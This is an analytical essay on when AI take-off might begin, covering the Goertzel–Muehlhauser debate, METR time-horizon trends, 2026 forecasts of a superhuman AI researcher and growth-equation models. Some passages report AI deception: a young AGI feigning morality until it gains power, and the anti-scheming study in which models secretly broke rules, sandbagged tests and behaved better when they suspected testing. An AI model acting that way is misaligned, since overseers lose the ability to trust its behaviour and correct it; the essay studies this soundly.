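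Goertzel is probably right that a system built to stay roughly as it is would be easier to make safe than one built to transform itself, but the goals he gave the Nanny amount to a short moral specification. It is supposed to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, so it would have to predict the considered opinions of billions of people. It is also supposed to be open-minded and listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its instructions, though Goertzel conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He called stating its goals precisely "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and wanted people to get a feel for how the Nanny behaved before giving it much power. This is sensible, but it means the Nanny needs its own trial period before take-off.

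### Whether the lessons would carry over

Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued most about what goals a highly intelligent system would end up with. The answer matters for whether to build a young AGI first, because lessons from it are useful only if they still apply to its more capable successors.

Goertzel recalled Salamon telling a Rutgers University class in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, a claim he calls the Scary Idea. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied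 him.

Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI will almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want, because what humans want is complex, fragile and still poorly understood. His argument did not depend on random minds. If the AGI's makers restrain it with fixed rules, it will look for ways around any rule that gets in the way of its goals. A young AGI might obey the same rules only because it could not yet think of a way around them, in which case its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what a more capable version would do.

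Goertzel thought that intelligence and goals were linked in practice. He thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. In his view, a system that learned from its dealings with the world would tend to drift away from such a goal. He said the same of Bostrom's example of an AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi, though a commenter pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi.

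He also objected to describing superhuman minds as optimisers, comparing this to a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what humans do. But if people understand superhuman minds as poorly as dogs understand people, his plan to draw a theory from artificial toddlers may reveal little about such minds. He also saw no reason for the Nanny to change the goals it was given, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that intelligent systems drift away from some of their goals. Both could be true if drift affects only stupid goals, or begins only well above the Nanny's level, but he had no evidence for either condition.

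Goertzel acknowledged that much of this was intuition. He strongly believed that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but thought he could rationally defend only the claim that it "might". He said his opponents' arguments were also much weaker than their convictions. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes a much stronger case. This fairly describes how technology gets built, but it doesn't help determine which order of work is safer.

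An unfriendly young AGI might also pretend to have learned morality until it had enough power to stop pretending, a possibility raised in the forum post *infant ai scenario*. Bieger and colleagues are probably right that an infant system could not do this. But it might become able to at some point in its education, and its teachers would then be unable to tell from its good behaviour whether it was pretending.

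### Learning from one released model after another

In its present form, Goertzel's view is that developers learn to make AI safe by releasing gradually stronger models and studying how each one behaves. OpenAI set this out in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, where it hoped that learning from weaker systems in use would help it avoid having only one chance to get a powerful one right. The statement also includes a version of Goertzel and Pitt's argument for building early. Many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly, partly because less spare computing power would then be available for a sudden jump.

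Released models have an advantage over the artificial toddlers of 2010 because millions of people use them for real work and encounter failures that a laboratory would never have thought to test for. Developers can then correct the next model. This works best for faults that users can easily notice, such as bad advice or a refusal to help with something harmless, and less well for a model that behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested.

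In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about rules against deceiving people, then looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in situations quite unlike those used in training. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

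This looks like a lesson that carried over to new situations, but the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. Raising their awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, and lowering it increased them. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, so the 0.4% may understate how often the trained model would act covertly in ordinary use.

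Studying young systems can still be useful, since the researchers found the problem by studying one. But the experiment means that good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it looks, and that researchers need tests a model cannot recognise as tests. Watching released models in ordinary use would help, but a company may keep its most capable models in-house for months before releasing them.

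## The case that trends and models can date the start

Some forecasters think they can use past trends to work out how fast AI systems will improve, and therefore how long researchers will have to study them at an early stage. They choose a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily, decide what score would mark take-off or a milestone just before it, and extend the trend until it reaches that score. Their best evidence is that one such trend has lasted since 2019, through several generations of models from competing companies. If they can show that take-off will probably start within a particular two-year period, that is precise enough for a planner to drop some projects and speed up others.

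### From the length of a task to a date

The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, which tests AI models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to do it. Models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so METR can estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a human programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 (March 2023) about 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours.

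METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, using models released since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it put the doubling time for this later period at 89 days, and most later estimates are close to four months. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

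To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs a current horizon H, a doubling time D and a threshold horizon H\*. The wait is then D × log₂(H\*/H). Suppose H is 16 hours, roughly the most that METR could measure reliably in spring 2026, and the threshold is a year of full-time work, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. Counting from spring 2026, that would take 20 months (to late 2027) if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 28 months (to mid-2028) if it doubles every four months, and 49 months (to spring 2030) if it doubles every seven months, the old rate.

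The threshold is harder to justify than the doubling time, because nobody knows what length of task an AI must handle to replace a researcher. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on software engineering, notes that people who use the chart this way have set the threshold for full automation anywhere from one month to 100 person-years.

| Threshold horizon | Wait at 89 days per doubling | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 7 months |
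|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | 40 months | 54 months | 95 months |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so setting the threshold twice as high as it should be makes the predicted date late by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling. But reasonable people differ about the threshold by a factor of 1,200, enough to move the date by more than three years even if they agree on the trend.

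In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the doubling time he assumes, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

The predicted date also depends on the required success rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, at 4 hours, while METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A forecaster who requires 80% therefore starts at least two doublings further back. The right rate depends on how easily a person can spot a failure and how much damage the failure does. A 50% success rate may be good enough for code that a test can check in seconds, but not for a training run that costs millions of dollars.

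Lee also points out that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. That interval covers nearly four doublings, or 15 months at the four-month rate. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it had to estimate how long people would need for them, which is less reliable than timing people as they do them.

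The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, while its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks from AI companies' work, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between the easily checked tasks and the ordinary ones equals about two years of progress.

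### Whether the pace is still changing

A straight line on METR's chart means that each doubling takes as long as the last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested that assumption in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) on four measures of progress: METR's horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; an index of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

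Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted those results best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

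Several other accelerating curves fit the data about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This makes a start date hard to predict, because curves that fit the past equally well can diverge sharply afterwards. The two lines imply that the pace rose once, when companies changed their training methods, and has been steady since. The pace would still be rising under a hyperbola, as one would expect if AI were increasingly helping to build AI.

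A small change in the shape of the curve has a large effect on the forecast dates. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The seven doublings to a year-long horizon would then take 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant four months each. The horizon would reach 100 years of work in about 30 months instead of 54, and would become infinite after 40.

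Growth in time horizons could also slow. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Companies could scale it up quickly at first because it used little of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, further growth has to come from buying more chips. The best guess in the post was that horizons would return to roughly the seven-month doubling during 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years at the fast rate would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, or two years ahead of it. METR's figure of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

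### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend should bend upwards. Lifland and colleagues therefore considered other evidence and came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

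On 10 November, five days after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. Most are forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

| Method | Main input | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
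| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Capability scores and estimates of past uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumption that software alone can sustain take-off | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | A speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI | February 2027 |

**Research taste** is skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It is widely thought to be the main reason human researchers are still needed. Lifland and colleagues assume that AI systems gain taste as their general capabilities rise, and they extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI has enough taste to be a SAR. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The calculation includes no further speed-up from automation. The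 dates are early because the recent rate of progress is far above the historical one.

**Labour uplift** is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the forecasters track how quickly the amount above 1 doubles. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff put their uplift from the company's best internal model at about 12, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. If that means uplift rose from 6 to 12, the amount above 1 slightly more than doubled, from 5 to 11. Extending the staff estimates exponentially gives mid-2028, the latest date in the set. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too cautious because it leaves out the effect of AI on its own development, but they also think people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

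There are good reasons to suspect that these answers are exaggerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people calibrate such answers badly.

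A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows how far personal gains can exceed company-wide ones. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can shorten the other half, AI that wrote all her code instantly would at most double her output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about his modelling, but some limit of this kind would explain how staff could report a twelvefold gain when their company's progress had only doubled in speed.

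**Automation levels** come from an index that Anthropic published in September. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of research work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Extrapolating the figures for the levels gives a SAR in late 2027, again without allowing for AI speeding up progress.

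Two data points aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. If the AL4 share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will pass 90% by about February 2027. Neither date predicts when a SAR would start, because people still supervise AL4 work, and Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached full autonomy in any area the company measured. Anthropic also used AI to help rate the work, so part of the rise could come from a change in the rater.

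Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate **uplift per index point**. They infer that each extra point on the ECI has recently been adding more to research speed than earlier points did, and they extend that increase in a straight line. They get December 2027 if the staff estimates of past uplift are right. A lower estimate of past uplift gives an earlier date. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, the whole speed-up has happened since then, so the rise has been steeper and the forecast is July 2027.

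Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Tom Davidson's toy model adds little to the case for that date. In the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements can keep the process going without more chips, but whether they can is a large part of what planners want to find out.

**The filtered AI Futures Model** is the most elaborate method. AI Futures Project built the original model, in which AI speeds up its own development as it improves. The forecasters draw values for the uncertain parameters, run the model with each set, and discard every simulated course of AI progress that doesn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November 2026. Among the remaining courses, the median date for a SAR is February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste forecast because the model includes further automation and AI in these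 courses usually had more taste to begin with. If the forecasters also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moves later because the speed-up in the remaining courses has been rising less steeply.

The February date comes from the small and unusual group of outcomes that pass this filter. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the true speed-up is lower than 1.7, the filter has selected the wrong outcomes. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total pace would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6 times, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each case.

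### Why the methods agree

Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, and the sixth falls about six months outside that year. This agreement is less impressive because most of the methods depend on evidence from Anthropic. The automation levels are the company's own ratings. The recent pace of progress and the 1.7-fold speed-up come from METR's study of the company, and the staff estimates of uplift that drew the most attention also come from Anthropic. The December date from uplift per index point also relies on the same kind of self-reports as the labour uplift forecast.

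The forecasts agree partly because they all extend the same steep stretch of 2026. Their agreement suggests that the exact method of extrapolation makes little difference if that stretch is real and continues, but it is almost no evidence that the stretch is real. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, nearly all the dates will be too early.

Infobae reports METR's warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. METR also warned of the opposite error, since automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training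 compute was not the cause, but other inputs could still have contributed.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Other evidence supports rapid progress more clearly than it supports a 2027 start. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on the company's own research, estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success on the longer tasks keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 80% of them by about September 2027. That would be a remarkable change in 18 months, but agents that still fail at a fifth of the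 tasks a researcher finishes in a day don't seem able to replace the whole research staff.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, had already made a forecast in May, based mostly on public benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he saw a 30% chance by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028, of an AI that could train a more powerful successor with no human involved. That milestone is close to a SAR. He made the forecast before METR's study, so he might give higher odds now.

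Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They also found no firm explanation for why their earlier model had so badly failed to predict the speed-up. This is a serious gap, because the filtered forecast uses the same model. If a flaw in the model's structure caused that failure, selecting the runs that happen to match the speed-up will not fix it.

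All their forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a planner puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 60% without a slowdown, and sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the end of the year, her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The assumption may not hold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their warning could help prevent what they forecast.

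### Whether benchmark gains reach research

The critics' main objection, made by Naam, is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of the 80% horizon derived from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

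Some of the difference comes from METR's choice to time generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. The required success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on real work is probably a few hours, more than ten times their 80% horizon. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the horizon.

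A fixed gap would only delay the forecast dates. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, which would turn a date in 2027 into one in 2029. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be a bigger problem for the forecasts because real tasks would then be on a slower trend and the delay would grow every year. Redwood Research estimates a much smaller gap, a factor of two or three for typical internal tasks, and it doesn't seem to be growing quickly. The two estimates use different success rates and comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. A planner should probably add some months to any date drawn from benchmarks, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether to add six or twenty.

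Even a very long task may not be much like a research project. Second Thoughts argues that someone who completes one part of a project also learns about the rest of it. She notices a useful trick or a flaw in the plan, and twenty such observations may lead her to rethink the whole approach. If separate AI agents do the parts and their memories disappear afterwards, that learning is lost. AI Futures Project concedes much of this when it doubts whether any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

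The objection matters most for taste, because the forecasts depend on AI acquiring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

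These results fit poorly with the filtered AI Futures Model, in which AI had typically reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR tested public models for this update, and the unreleased ones at Anthropic may do better. Low scores can also rise quickly. Clark points out that success on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, went from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. But a computer can check a software fix in seconds, so companies can train a model on thousands of them. Learning whether a new research direction was good may take months, which makes taste much harder to train this way.

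## The case that there will be no distinct start

Gradualists doubt that people will be able to date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, even in hindsight, though anyone who forecasts it assumes they could. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, and their share of this work keeps growing. If it grows smoothly, research will speed up smoothly too, and any date given for the start of take-off will be arbitrary.

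Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, took a similar view early in 2026. He expected the big AI companies to automate a large part of their research within a year or two. But he wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that this was unlikely to happen "in one recognizably discrete event", and that in an important sense it was already happening, mostly out of public view. He compared the public to someone standing by a road as one car passes at 200 miles an hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The drivers know the difference is huge, but the person by the road may not notice it. Most people already can't keep track of AI progress, so they might not notice if it sped up greatly.

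This point concerns what outsiders would notice, and a change can be sharp even if they miss it. Ball also describes a second possibility, in which the faster car learns to fly, and says that nobody knows which is right. Showing that the change itself would be gradual requires an argument about how AI improves.

### Hanson's economy and Christiano's test

The economist Robin Hanson made such an argument in 2008, in a public debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected AI to advance as other industries do, through many modest improvements that different firms make, copy and sell to one another, so no single project would get far ahead. Because growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, he thought the world economy might one day double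 every few weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement differs from ordinary progress because the AI improves the system that is doing the improving. He expected such a process either to stall or to accelerate sharply. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

Ten years later Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, proposed calling take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. To double in four, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. In a slow take-off, people would therefore live through several years of unheard-of growth before the most extreme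 changes.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky, answering him in 2021, agreed that there would be earlier systems but denied that their effects would be proportionate. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor produced very little power an hour before it became critical, and that chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but not even a small space programme. Christiano had already explained the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to build things, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are aiming for. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might be different.

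He also expected world output to be one of the last things to change. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour, but regulators would take as long as before to approve it. This is a serious problem for the test, even for someone who expects gradual progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI might become much better at the easily checked work of improving algorithms without becoming much better at most of the work that people pay for. Software progress would then accelerate while the economy did not, and a planner waiting for 19% growth would get no warning.

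### The growth equation

Many economic models of the loop reduce to one equation. Let A be the level of AI software, on a scale where today's level is 1, and suppose that

dA/dt = g·A^p

The left side is how fast the software is improving. On the right, g is today's growth rate, and p measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. If A rises by 1%, the improvement made each year rises by about p%.

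Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g·A^(p−1). If p is 1, this rate is constant and the software improves exponentially. If p is below 1, the rate falls as the software improves, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The rate rises with progress only if p is above 1.

If p is greater than 1, the equation implies that A reaches infinity on a definite date. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/(g·A^p), and summing these times from A = 1 to infinity gives 1/(g(p−1)). Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so this "runaway" date is best read as the point by which the equation must have stopped applying. The table assumes that g is 1 a year, which at p = 1 multiplies A by 2.7 each year, close to the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues use.

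| p | A after one year | A after three years | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 14 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 2,150 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |

After a year, software with p = 1.1 is only about 11% ahead of software with p = 0.9, and no current measure of AI progress is accurate enough to tell them apart reliably. Yet the first will run away in ten years, while the second never will. The runaway date depends on the gap between p and 1, and halving that gap doubles the wait. A forecaster who estimates p at 1.1, with a possible error of 0.05 either way, has to give a range from 6.7 to 20 years. If the possible error is 0.1, the range runs from five years to never. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz similarly warns that slight differences in acceleration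 can greatly change when things happen.

The equation also supports the gradualists' main claim, because the growth it describes has no distinct start. With p = 1.1, the growth rate doubles only once the software has become a thousand times better. If p rose gradually from 0.95 to 1.05 over the coming months, a company would pass from a feedback loop that slows down to one that accelerates, and its staff would see almost no change in the pace of their work.

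But predicting when AI will reach a particular level of ability is much easier than predicting when growth will run away. In the table, the time to a thousandfold gain varies from about three years to ten, which is a wide range but one that a planner could use. Even at p = 0.9, where growth slows throughout, the software eventually reaches that level.

Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode is true of this equation in the long run, since steady growth requires p to be exactly 1. But the claim is misleading over a few years, because at p = 0.9 software still becomes 14 times better in three years, which few people would call fizzling.

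### Why p is hard to pin down

In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model of the loop, p is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. Past progress usually makes further progress harder because people find the easy improvements first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this effect is well below 1. The second is the effect through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. If the direct effect is 0.4, the effect through AI has to be more than 0.6 before growth sustains itself.

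*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a version in which AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently that AI runs, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Then p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, the loop runs away when β is 0.5 (p = 1.1) but not when β is 0.7 (p = 0.9). Ord points out that measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy, so they will be of little help in predicting what happens next if they fall anywhere near the borderline.

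The exponent p may also change. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. An AI that produced ideas a hundred times faster would speed up research only a little if the company could test no more of them than before. As A rose, experiments would increasingly limit research, and p would fall.

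Suppose p is 1.3 until software is ten times better than today, and 0.9 afterwards because computing power has become scarce. The software takes 1.7 years to become ten times better, by which time its growth rate has doubled. The growth rate then falls so slowly that it returns to its original level only after a further thousandfold improvement. A forecaster who measured p correctly at the beginning would have predicted runaway growth after 3.3 years, but it would never happen.

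Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and think AI is likely to cause some, because it will help with some parts of development more than others. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that stage comes to need no computing power at all. There is also some evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. If so, better algorithms may help little unless companies also keep buying more chips.

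AI companies may well be able to buy more chips and data, because more capable AI earns more money. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop, from capability to revenue to chips and data, could push growth past the threshold even if software improvements alone would not. They expect it to be slower than the software loop. It could also be limited by local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

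### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and each gain feeds back into research immediately. But a company has to build a new system before it can use it, and Ord thinks forecasters have neglected how long this takes. He calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time."

He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, about how long a large training run can last, computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and their speed then doubles every three months. After four years they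 are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas in Solomonoff's model they are infinitely fast.

Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, growth can run away to infinity in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds take a finite total time. The size of each gain hardly matters. Even enormous gains can't produce runaway growth if there is a shortest possible round, but small gains can if the rounds shrink fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shrink the rounds towards zero. Growth that keeps accelerating without running away is therefore the normal case when improvement comes in rounds, although it requires a rare coincidence in the continuous models.

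Ord finds a sequence of stages plausible. AI progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, each generation of AI takes less time to develop and the growth rate climbs. When generation times can't get any shorter, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. Take-off is the second stage, and it begins with a growth rate only just higher than before. Its end might be easier to date than its start, because generation times would stop falling. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

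He also warns against reading much into a curve that goes to infinity. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kinds of task METR uses, even if that model were poor at everything else. A hyperbola fitted to time horizons could therefore reach infinity on a date when nothing dramatic happens.

Take-off could still be dangerous without a distinct start. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

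### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop could already sustain itself. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set this at 1 because both have been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They put this at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with computing power. The third, how much a more capable AI adds to research, is the hardest to measure, so they calculated how large it would need to be. They got 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

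Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the loop is even weaker. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

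That conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. One estimate in their review is that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If that is right, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% a point and the loop meets it. Another estimate, for small models, is 1.5 times a year, which raises the threshold to over 40%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. With the threshold this uncertain, nobody can use the calculation to predict when a runaway would start.

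Naam thinks the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' two figures imply only about 1.8 times. The two estimates are compatible if AI has helped much less than Anthropic's staff believe. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give Naam's range if AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times.

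Naam also separates milder kinds of self-improvement from the runaway kind. AI already makes researchers more productive, and strong models can train weaker ones. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. At OpenAI, models working without help completed only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. At that rate, they would finish about 22% of projects with ten such steps if any failure ruined the project. This estimate is too low because real projects allow for checking and second attempts, but it explains why models that do well on short tasks can't yet do research independently. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

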